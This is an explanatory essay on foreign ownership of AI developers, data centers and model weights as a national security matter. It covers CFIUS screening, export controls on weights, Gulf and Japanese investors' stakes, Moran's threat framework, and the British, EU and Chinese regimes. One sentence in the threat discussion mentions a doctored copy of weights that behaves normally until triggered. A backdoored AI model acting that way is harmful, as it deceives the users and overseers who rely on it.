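# Foreign ownership of AI developers, data centers and model weights as a national security question

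## Who owns AI companies and what governments fear from foreign owners

Foreign ownership of a company becomes a national security question when a government depends on what the company makes or fears what a rival could do with it. Governments have raised this question over ports, steel mills, chip factories and a dating app, and they now raise it over AI. A buyer can own three different kinds of AI asset: frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models; compute, meaning the specialized chips and the data centers that house them; and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it.

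Governments usually rely on investment screening, which reviews foreign purchases of companies, shares or land for national security risks. Pandya (2026), in *A Controlling Interest*, compared eleven large economies and found a significant screening regime in every one except Brazil. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, reviews these deals. CFIUS can clear a deal outright or subject to a mitigation agreement, a binding set of conditions that the investor accepts. It can also recommend that the president block the deal or order a forced divestiture, which requires the investor to sell what it has already bought.

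### Shares, votes and seats

Equity is a share in a company's value. It usually carries one vote per share, but a company can grant equity and votes separately. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it had to publish its structure before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. Class A, which is sold to the public, carries one vote per share. Class N has the same claim on the company's value but ordinarily no vote, and its holders are mostly business partners. A single Class F share, which has no economic value, gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Class T belongs to a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of the board. Employees get Class E, which votes only on a few limited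 matters. An investor with 2 percent of the Class A shares would therefore cast about 1 percent of the votes on general matters and have no say over the directors the trust elects.

An investor's ownership stake can differ widely from its voting power under such a structure. Amazon was to own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), and neither was to have ordinary voting control. But Class N shares generally convert into voting Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so officials who screen investments have to consider that a sale can create new voting rights.

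The board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves large decisions and sees confidential papers. An investor who puts in enough money may negotiate the right to name a director, or an observer, who attends the meetings and reads the papers but does not vote. Screening law cares a great deal about these rights. CFIUS uses the power to appoint directors, Pandya notes, as one way of deciding whether it may review a deal at all. Control, in this body of law, means the power to decide important matters of a company, and an investor can have it without a majority of the shares. A minority stake is a holding too small to control the company by votes, with or without a board seat or access to information. (How much a minority stake gives its holder in practice is one of the main disputes in this field.)

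Much of the money arrives through funds, which makes the owners harder to identify. In a typical private fund, a manager chooses the investments and casts the votes, while outside investors supply most of the cash and take no part in the decisions. The company's share register lists the fund as the shareholder. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that private equity firms do not have to disclose their investors, and that state money can pass through subsidiaries and holding companies until its origin is hard to trace. The nationality of such a holding depends on whether one goes by the fund's manager or its investors. *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, closed a $49 billion fund in July 2026 with backers from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. A North American institution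 may thus own part of an American developer through an Abu Dhabi fund, with an Emirati manager controlling the stake.

A shareholder in an AI developer has a claim on its profits, and on the staff, contracts, code and know-how that earn them, but is not entitled to a copy of the model. In a data center, the building, the chips and the model running on them may belong to three separate companies. A model's weights are stored as a file, which for a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without owning shares in the developer, and a forced sale of shares does not recover the file.

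### Foreign holders in December 2026

MGX has the widest range of holdings. Two Abu Dhabi organizations launched it in 2024: Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), and G42, an AI company that American officials once criticized for its ties to China. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) lists MGX's stakes in three leading American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. According to Semafor, Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds but later reversed that position.

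The published sums are mostly totals for financing rounds in which MGX was one investor among many. MGX already held some Anthropic stock when it co-led a $30 billion round that valued the company at $380 billion. It joined the next round, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and bought more shares in the public offering. It also co-led a $122 billion round at OpenAI, its fifth follow-on investment in that company, and took part in a $20 billion round at xAI. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) is the source for all of these figures. It also relays the only figure for MGX alone, an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares at the close of the first day's trading on November 19.

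MGX's percentage stake in Anthropic is not public, but its $20 billion gain narrows the range. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at that close at roughly $1.75 trillion. The stake must be worth more than the gain, so it exceeds 1.1 percent of the company. A 5 percent stake would have been worth about $87 billion and cost MGX some $67 billion, more than the entire $65 billion round. The stake is therefore between 1 and 5 percent, probably toward the lower end. That still places MGX among Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding strategic shareholders and founders, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report on the offering.

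SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, has by far the largest foreign stake with a published percentage. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced a further $30 billion for OpenAI, which would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13 percent. SoftBank paid in three installments of $10 billion, the last on October 1, as 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reported from SoftBank's November results. SoftBank is a private-sector company from an allied country. The Emirati investor MGX has a stake in Anthropic several times smaller than SoftBank's in OpenAI, but it causes more unease because MGX's chairman also advises a head of state on security.

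Two Singaporean state investment companies, GIC and Temasek, have invested in Anthropic. GIC, which manages the government's reserves, led Anthropic's February funding round (GIC, 2026) and co-led its $65 billion round in May, in which Temasek also invested (GIC, 2026). The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has invested in xAI. Semafor names the Qatari and Saudi investors but gives no sums or percentages. SpaceX has absorbed xAI, so a stake in xAI is now a stake in a company that also launches American military satellites.

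Some foreign holders are not state funds. TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, joined six American suppliers in agreeing to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, leaving $6 billion for TSMC Partners and the other four. Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, paid $50 million in 2024 for Anthropic shares that had belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Anthropic did not issue those shares to him, and now that the company trades on the Nasdaq, any foreign buyer with a brokerage account can acquire Class A shares without asking it.

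Disclosure rules explain most of the missing percentages. An American listing prospectus names directors, officers and holders of more than 5 percent, according to a guide to Anthropic's filing by Allocations, which sells software for private investment funds. A state fund with 3 percent of a trillion-dollar company can therefore go unnamed. OpenAI has disclosed less because it submitted its first listing papers confidentially in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), so the public can't see a table of shareholders in them. The 13 percent figure comes from SoftBank, which has to inform its own shareholders.

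The same investors are buying data centers. In October 2025, MGX and its partners, including the infrastructure arm of the asset manager BlackRock, agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. They have since completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand the business. MGX also owns part of the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States, according to The National. The pledges in political announcements are far larger, but they are a poor guide to ownership. Rostoum counts $10.5 trillion in investment pledges to the United States since 2025, about half of it from foreign governments, including $1.4 trillion from the Emirates and $1.2 trillion from Qatar. She acknowledges that some of the money may never arrive, and skepticism is warranted because Qatar's pledge is more than five times its annual economic output.

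### Moran's three threats

In *Three Threats* (Peterson Institute for International Economics, 2009), the Georgetown University economist Theodore Moran divided fears about foreign buyers into three kinds. A foreign owner might delay, refuse or attach conditions to the supply of something the host country cannot do without. It might take technology or expertise and use it, or let its government use it, to harm the host country. Or it might plant a person or device in the company to spy or commit sabotage.

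Moran's main contribution was a test for the threats on his list. A threat is credible, he argued, only where the industry is concentrated, close substitutes are few and switching to them is costly. When the Russian steelmaker Evraz bought Oregon Steel, a hostile owner could have stopped deliveries, but American customers could have bought from dozens of other mills. When the Chinese company Lenovo bought IBM's personal computer business, it acquired know-how that many manufacturers already had. Politicians had complained about such deals mainly because of the buyer's nationality. Moran wanted them to consider the target company's market as well, and he judged that most foreign acquisitions posed no plausible threat.

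For an AI developer, denial would mean that its owner cuts off an army, a power company or an allied country. Several companies sell comparable models, so by Moran's test the danger looks moderate, although a customer who has built software and procedures around one model cannot switch overnight. The test also assumes that the substitutes are independent of the buyer, and MGX has invested in three of them. Its stakes do not let it shut anything down, but a regulator who approved each stake because the other two developers remained would be counting companies that MGX partly owns as independent substitutes. The technology threat looks worse because only a handful of companies know how to train a frontier model, and an outsider who learned their methods would gain something it could not buy on the open market. As for espionage, people type legal, medical and military matters into these systems,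 and an insider might read them or tamper with how a model behaves. Rostoum adds that it matters who governs these private companies because armed forces now use frontier models for intelligence analysis and targeting, a concern that does not fit neatly under any of Moran's headings.

The concerns rank differently for a data center, where the first is that the owner can lock out a tenant or decline to renew a lease. The harm depends on how much spare capacity there is elsewhere. An ordinary property market would have plenty, but when nearly every site with enough electricity already has a tenant, a replacement may take years to build. The building contains little technology worth stealing apart from the machines inside it, which include advanced chips and, whenever a model runs there, a working copy of its weights. A spy would want the landlord's physical access to those machines.

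With weights, there is almost no denial threat, because the developer's own copy still works after someone else obtains one. The technology threat is at its most direct, because the file contains the result of the training and a leak can't be undone. Sabotage takes the form of a doctored copy that a careless user installs and that behaves normally until something triggers it. Having a copy of the weights can also protect users against denial. For a hospital in Warsaw or Nairobi that uses an American model over the internet, the foreign owner to worry about is American, because Washington or the developer can cut off access. If the hospital had a copy of the weights on its own machines, the model would keep working.

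Moran was writing about takeovers, in which the buyer owns the whole company and can direct its employees, so each of the three threats follows easily. An investor with a 2 percent stake and no board seat would need another way to do the same harm, and Moran's framework does not identify one.

### How American screening arose

After the 1973 oil embargo, the oil-exporting states had more dollars than they could spend at home, and Americans worried about what they would buy. In response, President Gerald Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) by executive order in 1975. The committee could study foreign investment but could not block it, and it met about ten times in its first five years.

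The US president's power to block foreign takeovers grew out of a quarrel with Japan. In 1986 the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu offered to buy 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneering American chipmaker that supplied the military. The secretaries of commerce and defense objected, and Fujitsu withdrew in 1987. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled oil services company, so the objection was plainly to Japanese strength in chips, not to foreign ownership as such. Officials felt they had bluffed, because no statute clearly allowed the president to block a purchase on national security grounds. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, named after Senator James Exon and Representative James Florio, which lets the president suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover that threatens to impair national security.

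Presidents rarely used it. Pandya counts only one intervention in the thirty-six years after 1975, George H. W. Bush's 1990 order that a Chinese state aerospace company sell MAMCO, an American maker of aircraft parts.

In 2006 Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, bought the British shipping firm P&O and with it the right to run terminals at six American ports. CFIUS reviewed the deal and cleared it. Congress found out afterwards, and members of both parties asked how an Arab state could have a role in port security less than five years after the attacks of September 2001. A House committee voted 62 to 2 to stop the deal, and Dubai Ports World promised to sell the American terminals. A 2007 law then gave CFIUS a statutory basis, required closer scrutiny of buyers that foreign governments control, and obliged it to report more to Congress. Twenty years after the ports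 dispute, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi, which belongs to the same federation as Dubai, owns shares in three of America's leading AI developers and has met far less protest.

Fujitsu and Dubai Ports World both gave way to pressure without receiving a presidential order. This supports Pandya's argument that screening works mainly through the standing threat of review, and it means that a count of formal prohibitions understates the effect of screening.

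Chinese investment prompted the most recent overhaul. During the 2010s Chinese investors bought small stakes in American technology start-ups, which the law did not cover because it dealt only with foreign control. In *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018), a study for the Pentagon, Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh found that 10 to 16 percent of American venture deals between 2015 and 2017 included Chinese money. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended CFIUS's reach to some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to technical information or a part in important decisions. The act also covered land near sensitive sites and made some filings compulsory. Orders have also become more common. Pandya lists nine interventions between 2012 and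 2025, with targets that include wind farms, chipmakers, hotel software, the dating app Grindr, a cryptocurrency mine beside a missile base in Wyoming and U.S. Steel, which a Japanese company wanted to buy.

This history has produced four positions on AI. Some people would bar foreign states from investing in frontier developers, because they do not trust any condition to bind a government once it is an owner. Others would accept investment from friendly countries on conditions, since developers need enormous sums and the investment ties those countries to American technology. Critics of both positions think ownership is the wrong thing to regulate. They would instead guard model weights and use export controls, which require a license to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. In countries that depend on foreign AI, advocates of national ownership want developers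 and data centers to be domestically owned so that nobody abroad can switch them off.

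## How screening law applies to a developer, a data center and model weights

Most CFIUS cases begin when a buyer and a seller report their own deal. They can file a declaration, a short form that the committee assesses within 30 days, or a notice, which describes the deal and the parties at length and carries a fee. Filing is mostly voluntary. Companies file anyway because clearance usually brings what the U.S. Department of the Treasury calls a "safe harbor," which means CFIUS will not reopen the deal unless the parties misled it or broke the conditions of clearance. If nobody files, the committee can open a case on its own, even years after the deal closes. One company can also request a review against the other's wishes. Pandya recounts that Qualcomm, an American chipmaker whose board was resisting a takeover by Singapore-based Broadcom, did this, and the president blocked the bid.

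### From filing to presidential order

After assessing a declaration, CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review itself, or tell the parties that it has reached no conclusion. Lawyers call that last response a "shoulder shrug", and Latham & Watkins notes that it gives no safe harbor. CFIUS received 140 declarations in 2025 and cleared about 66 percent of them, according to Pillsbury, while its requests for a full notice rose from 17 to 36. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) therefore advises companies that cannot risk closing without approval to start with a notice.

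CFIUS reviews a notice for up to 45 days. If doubts remain, it investigates for up to 45 more, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide. These limits add up to 120 days, but the process can take longer because the review period starts only when CFIUS accepts the notice as complete, and parties who run out of time often withdraw and file again. Fenwick reports that 55 percent of the notices in 2025 went to an investigation, 29 percent were withdrawn, and 1 percent ended with a presidential decision. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices that year, more than investors from any other country except China and Japan.

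During these weeks the committee assesses threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the buyer's intent and ability to do harm, and the director of national intelligence supplies an assessment of it. Vulnerability is what the American company has that somebody could exploit. Consequence is the damage to national security if the buyer did exploit it. If a Canadian pension fund and a fund controlled by a hostile state asked for the same seat on an AI developer's board, the vulnerability and consequence would be the same and only the threat would differ. Much of the evidence about the threat would be classified.

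If the committee finds a risk, it first looks for conditions that would contain it. *The CFIUS Review That Will Never Be* (Singh, 2025) describes several, such as a firewall between the investor and sensitive information, an American proxy who casts the investor's votes, or an observer who reports on the board's compliance. When no condition looks sufficient, the decision passes to the president. To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign owner might act to impair national security, and that other laws do not protect it adequately. The second finding matters for AI because a fund could argue that export controls already protect the weights. The fund would have to persuade the president, since no court can review the finding.

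*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) shows the limits of what a court can do when the president orders a foreign-owned company to sell. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the navy used for training. It had not sought clearance first, and in 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the statute bars judges from reviewing the president's security judgment. But because Ralls already owned the projects, the court held that due process entitled it to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The ruling did not let Ralls keep the wind farms, which it later sold under a settlement. A state fund ordered to give up shares in an AI developer could expect similar procedural rights, but the evidence that decided the case would probably be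 classified, and the fund would not be entitled to see it.

### Which stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business, whatever the business makes. Its newer power to review foreign stakes that don't give control covers only a "TID U.S. business", named for the three sensitive categories of technology, infrastructure and data. The infrastructure category is defined by lists and can look arbitrary. In one official example that FindLaw reproduces, the company that guards the gate of a large oil storage site qualifies, but the company that made the fence does not.

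A frontier developer with a popular chatbot almost certainly qualifies through its data. The rules cover health, financial and some other kinds of information once a company holds it on more than a million people, and users tell chatbots about both their health and their finances. It is less clear whether an ordinary data center qualifies, because the infrastructure list includes only data centers at the landing points of undersea cables. A cloud company that stores customers' records may qualify through that data, but a landlord that supplies only floor space, power and cooling may not.

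According to FindLaw's *Covered investment*, a minority stake in such a business becomes a "covered investment" if it gives the investor a board or observer seat, the right to nominate a director, important non-public technical information, or a part in decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data. Voting one's shares does not count as taking part in decisions. The stake can be any size. In a Treasury example, a foreign investor owns 4 percent of a port terminal company and may approve or reject the terminal's customers. That right gives the committee jurisdiction over the stake, but a right to decide who claims a tax credit would not.

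U.S. Department of the Treasury regulations count a broad range of decisions, including those about research budgets, cybersecurity procedures, supply arrangements and strategic partnerships. Access that an investor gets through a customer or supplier contract can also count. This matters for AI because many investors also sell developers chips or computing capacity, so a shareholder with no vote might still gain a say through the supply contract.

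But two of these rights depend on whether the developer's models are critical technology. The rules define the protected technical information as what someone needs to make a critical technology, or as non-public knowledge of critical infrastructure. If a model is neither, an investor could learn how the developer trains frontier models, and that access alone would not make its stake a covered investment. Under Moran's technology threat, such access would be the main worry. A developer that qualifies only through its data is still open to review if the investor gets a board or observer seat, or a say over the data.

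Investors often cite an exemption from the rules on control for stakes of up to 10 percent of the votes held solely as a passive investment. Under the Treasury's strict test of passivity, the holder must neither have control nor plan to exercise it, must have none of the special rights above, must have no purpose other than passive investment, and must do nothing inconsistent with that purpose. A holder with 2 percent of the votes and an observer seat fails this test.

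Under an exception for investment funds, a foreign investor can put money into a fund with an American manager, and even sit on its advisory board, without making a covered investment. The investor must not control the fund or its decisions, or have access to technical information from the company the fund invests in. An example in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, describes such an investor. MGX cannot use this exception for the funds it runs because it is a foreign manager.

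### When investors must file

Two kinds of deal require a filing at least 30 days before closing. The first involves foreign governments. Under eCFR's *Substantial interest*, an investor must file if it acquires 25 percent or more of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state holds 49 percent or more of the votes in the investor. For a fund run by a general partner, the 49 percent test applies to the state's stake in the general partner, so a state could provide nearly all of the fund's capital and own 40 percent of the general partner without meeting the test.

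When a state owns part of an investor through a chain of companies, a small change in one stake can decide whether the investor must report. Suppose a state owns 75 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of the investor. The rules treat a majority parent as owning all of its subsidiary, so the state's share of the investor counts as 75 percent and the trigger applies. If the holding company owns 49 percent instead, and is not the parent on other grounds, the state's share is 36.75 percent (0.75 × 0.49) and the trigger does not apply.

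The other trigger concerns critical technology and has no minimum stake. Under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, it applies when an investor gains control of, or makes a covered investment in, a company whose critical technology would need an American license for export to that investor or to anyone holding at least 25 percent of the investor's votes. The test disregards most license exceptions, so an investor may have to file even if the company could lawfully export the technology to the investor's country without applying for a license. One of the few exemptions covers common encryption software, which spares many ordinary software deals from this requirement.

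The penalty for failing to make a mandatory filing can be as much as the value of the deal. CFIUS made two formal findings of failure to file in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins. CFIUS does not give advisory opinions on whether a filing is mandatory, according to Paul, Weiss, so companies cannot remove the risk by asking first.

### Are model weights a critical technology?

This body of law defines "critical technology" by referring to other lists. The definition in eCFR's *Critical technologies* covers munitions, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and toxins, items on the Commerce Department's export-control list that Commerce restricts for specified reasons, and emerging technologies controlled under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It does not mention AI, so Singh's statement that critical technologies include artificial intelligence holds only for AI that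 one of these export controls covers.

Commerce added model weights to its export control list in January 2025. Its AI diffusion rule, which mostly concerned chips and data centers, created entry 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. According to Faegre Drinker, Commerce controlled these weights for reasons of "regional stability" and required a license for every destination. Regional stability is one of the reasons for control that make a listed item a critical technology. As a side effect, a French or Japanese company that took an observer seat at a developer of such a model would have had to file with CFIUS, however small its stake.

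Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and planned to rescind it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule, which remained legally in effect. Pillsbury therefore advises exporters of large models' weights to keep checking their transactions against it. People often describe the rule as already rescinded, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* does.

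The CFIUS test is whether a license "would be required", and a promise not to punish violations does not remove that requirement. Read literally, the rules therefore made the weights of the largest closed models critical technology as of May 2026. That seems to be the better reading of the law. In practice, CFIUS seems more likely to be lenient, because Commerce sits on the committee, which would look foolish penalizing an investor who had believed a Commerce announcement.

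Export controls became a second route on June 12, 2026, when Commerce sent Anthropic a letter about two models it had released three days earlier, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners. The letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, called it the first export control to target specific AI models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 it dropped the requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious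 activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

Whether the two models became critical technology during those eighteen days depends on the letter's legal basis. Commerce cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It restricts who may receive an item without adding the item to any list, so it cannot make the item critical technology. The other, part of section 1758, allows interim controls on emerging technology. The CFIUS definition includes emerging technologies "controlled under section 1758" and does not also require a list or a published rule, so its plain wording favors treating the models as critical technology.

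There are good arguments that the answer is no. Section 1758 provides for an interagency process to identify the technologies it covers, as CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* shows. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler may be right about interim controls, but it would be odd for a list that determines other people's legal duties to include a technology that nobody has formally identified. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used this power before, so there is no earlier practice to consult. The letter was also secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16, so for four days investors could have owed a filing because of a document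 they could not read.

Much of the legal criticism of the letter concerns whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user who types a question receives an answer, never the weights or the code, and calling that a release of technology is a considerable stretch, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had for years told cloud companies that remote access was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada made similar arguments in a lawsuit filed on June 23. These objections would help an investor very little, because CFIUS would care about the investor's access to weights or training methods, and the same essay accepts that access to the weights probably is a release of technology.

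One route can also rule out the other. Section 1758 applies only to technologies that are not already critical through another export control. If the diffusion rule's entry for weights is still law, the weights of models above its threshold were already critical technology when the letter arrived, so section 1758 could not apply to them. If the entry is not law, only the letter could make weights critical technology.

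The question is unsettled. The June letter should not affect new deals, because the rules fix a technology's status on an early date, normally the day the parties sign a binding agreement. The letter came after investors had signed up to Anthropic's May funding round, and buyers in the November offering acted too late to be affected by it. But an investor who signed on June 20 for an observer seat would have had a problem. The next such letter will create the same problem unless Commerce first puts the models on a public list. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing holding category for new technologies. Items in that category carry a regional stability control, so a listing there would also settle the matter for CFIUS.

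### Four invented cases

Suppose a sovereign wealth fund, wholly owned by a state with no exemption from the American rules, buys 3 percent of a frontier developer and receives only ordinary shares. Because the fund gains neither control nor any of the rights that define a covered investment, CFIUS has no jurisdiction and the fund does not have to file.

If the fund also gets an observer seat, the committee can review the stake, because the developer's user data makes it a TID business. The government trigger does not apply because it starts at 25 percent. The fund must still file 30 days before closing if the weights are critical technology and exporting them to its country would require a license. Otherwise filing is voluntary, unless the developer has other technology that triggers the requirement. Whether the weights make filing mandatory depends on a rule whose status is disputed and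 which Commerce has stopped enforcing.

If the same fund next buys 26 percent of the votes, it must file whatever the status of the weights, because its stake exceeds 25 percent, the state owns the whole fund and the developer holds sensitive data. CFIUS would probably also ask whether the fund had gained control, since a holder of 26 percent may well be the largest shareholder. The 25 percent threshold applies to votes, not shares. At Anthropic, the founders hold just over half of the votes on general matters, so 26 percent of the Class A stock would carry only about 13 percent of those votes. If CFIUS counted those votes, a fund would need slightly more than half of all Class A shares to reach the threshold, and buying Class N stock, which ordinarily has no vote, would not bring it closer.

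In the third case the fund buys an empty field and builds a data center on it. CFIUS's general powers apply to an existing "U.S. business", which CustomsMobile's *U.S. business* defines as an entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States. An empty field doesn't meet that definition. If the fund instead bought a company that already operated data centers, CFIUS could review the purchase as a change of control. The committee can also review purchases and leases of land, but only in or near certain ports and airports or close to listed military sites, according to a Treasury rulemaking on govinfo. Elsewhere the fund can build without a review. It can then rent the finished building to an American AI developer, and CFIUS cannot review that lease because the fund acquires no interest in the developer. A state fund might therefore obtain physical custody of the machines that run a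 frontier model without any screening, even though a 3 percent stake with a board observer seat is open to review. President Trump's investment policy memorandum of February 2025 proposed to extend the committee's authority over such construction, in consultation with Congress, with AI as a particular concern.

In the last case, the developer is listed on the Nasdaq and valued at $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was on its first day of trading, so a 5 percent holding costs about $87 billion. A fund that buys shares on the exchange and gets no special rights is in the same position as the fund in the first case, so CFIUS has no jurisdiction over the purchase, despite its size.

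Securities law requires an investor who comes to own more than 5 percent of a class of registered voting shares to disclose it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An investor who may want to influence the company must file a Schedule 13D within five business days, giving its identity, citizenship or place of organization, source of money and purpose. Passive investors can use the shorter Schedule 13G, and some institutions get more time. Because the 5 percent is calculated separately for each class, a holding worth well below $87 billion may require disclosure if the company has several classes. Non-voting shares do not count unless the holder can soon convert them into voting shares. Investors who act together must add up their holdings, but two funds that belong to the same state may each hold just under 5 percent without disclosing it if they really decide separately.

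The main source on shareholdings below 5 percent is Form 13F. Investment managers, including foreign ones, that use American markets and have discretion over at least $100 million in listed American shares must publish their holdings every quarter, 45 days after the quarter ends. For a company that listed in November 2026, the first such reports would come in mid-February 2027. The reports name the manager who makes the investment decisions, but not the investors behind a private fund. Congress wrote these rules to inform other investors, and nobody at the Securities and Exchange Commission examines the filings for threats to national security.

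### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 has a simpler filing rule. Any buyer, British or foreign, that acquires more than 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company active in one of 17 sensitive sectors must notify the government first, and a deal closed without approval is legally void. AI is one of the sectors. The regulations define it as technology that enables a device or software to perceive its surroundings through data, interpret data in a way that approximates cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions toward an objective, but they require notification only if the company works on AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. A frontier developer whose models find software flaws would struggle to argue that it does no cybersecurity work.

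The British government can also call in smaller stakes that give material influence over a company, and purchases of assets, including land, software, algorithms and other valuable information. Ministers could therefore examine a sale of model weights even if no shares changed hands, or the purchase of land for a data center. Ministers use the power sparingly. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary for the London defense institute RUSI, reports that in 2025–26 the government called in 4.4 percent of 1,220 notified deals and issued nine final orders, one of which blocked a deal. British buyers were involved in 52 percent of the call-ins and Chinese buyers in 30 percent. The government has also agreed to revise the list of sectors, including clearer rules on data infrastructure, but this still needs secondary legislation.

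The European Union's 2019 screening regulation lets member states consider an investment's effects on critical technologies, including artificial intelligence, which it does not define. Under a revision that the Council and the European Parliament agreed in December 2025, every member state must have a screening system that covers a common minimum of sectors, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. The European Commission's original 2024 proposal described AI with a list of technologies, from cloud computing to language processing and object recognition, that was much wider than the British definition. The revision also covers investors based in the EU but controlled from outside it. National governments still make the final decision on each deal, so a developer in Paris and one in Warsaw may face different decisions about the same shareholder.

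China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021, require foreign investors to report in advance if they would gain actual control of a company in an important field. The measures do not define AI. A developer would fall under "important information technology and internet products and services" or "key technologies", and officials decide what is important or key. Control includes any stake of 50 percent or more, and smaller stakes that let the investor significantly influence the company's decisions. Investors in defense-related businesses or sites near military facilities must report even if they would not gain control. New projects also count as investments, so a foreign fund planning to build on an empty field would have to consider filing in China, while American law might not cover the project. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, the decision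 is final, so a foreign investor does not get even the limited hearing that Ralls obtained in the United States.

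## The case for keeping foreign states out of AI developers

A foreign state can buy tens of billions of dollars of shares in an American AI developer without a security review, as long as it gets no board seat, technical information or say in the company's decisions. Supporters of exclusion would close that gap with a ban or a low ownership cap, because they doubt that reviewing each deal more closely would be enough. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use models that only a few companies can build, and MGX already owns shares in three of those companies.

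The worst outcome, a foreign state obtaining a copy of the weights, would be permanent, so small yearly risks add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five state investors each had a 1 percent chance per year of obtaining a developer's weights. Over ten years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 39.5 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). But a state can also try to steal weights without owning shares, so excluding it removes only the risk that ownership adds. If ownership raised each state's yearly chance from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, excluding all five would cut the ten-year risk only from 42.5 to 39.5 percent. The case for exclusion depends on ownership raising the risk by much more than that.

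Supporters also argue that a fixed rule leaves less room for lobbying, because every buyer has a reason to lobby officials who decide deal by deal. In July 2026 the Commerce Department eased controls on chip sales to the Emirates. Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate banking committee, objected that this gave G42 license-free access to advanced chips and promised MGX favorable treatment, after the royal behind both companies had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Under a statutory cap, officials could not give MGX favorable treatment on share purchases, and a buyer who wanted a larger stake would have to publicly persuade Congress to change the law.

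### Adversaries or all foreign governments

Few critics of foreign stakes defend this whole argument. Most defend one part of it, and they disagree about which states are the problem.

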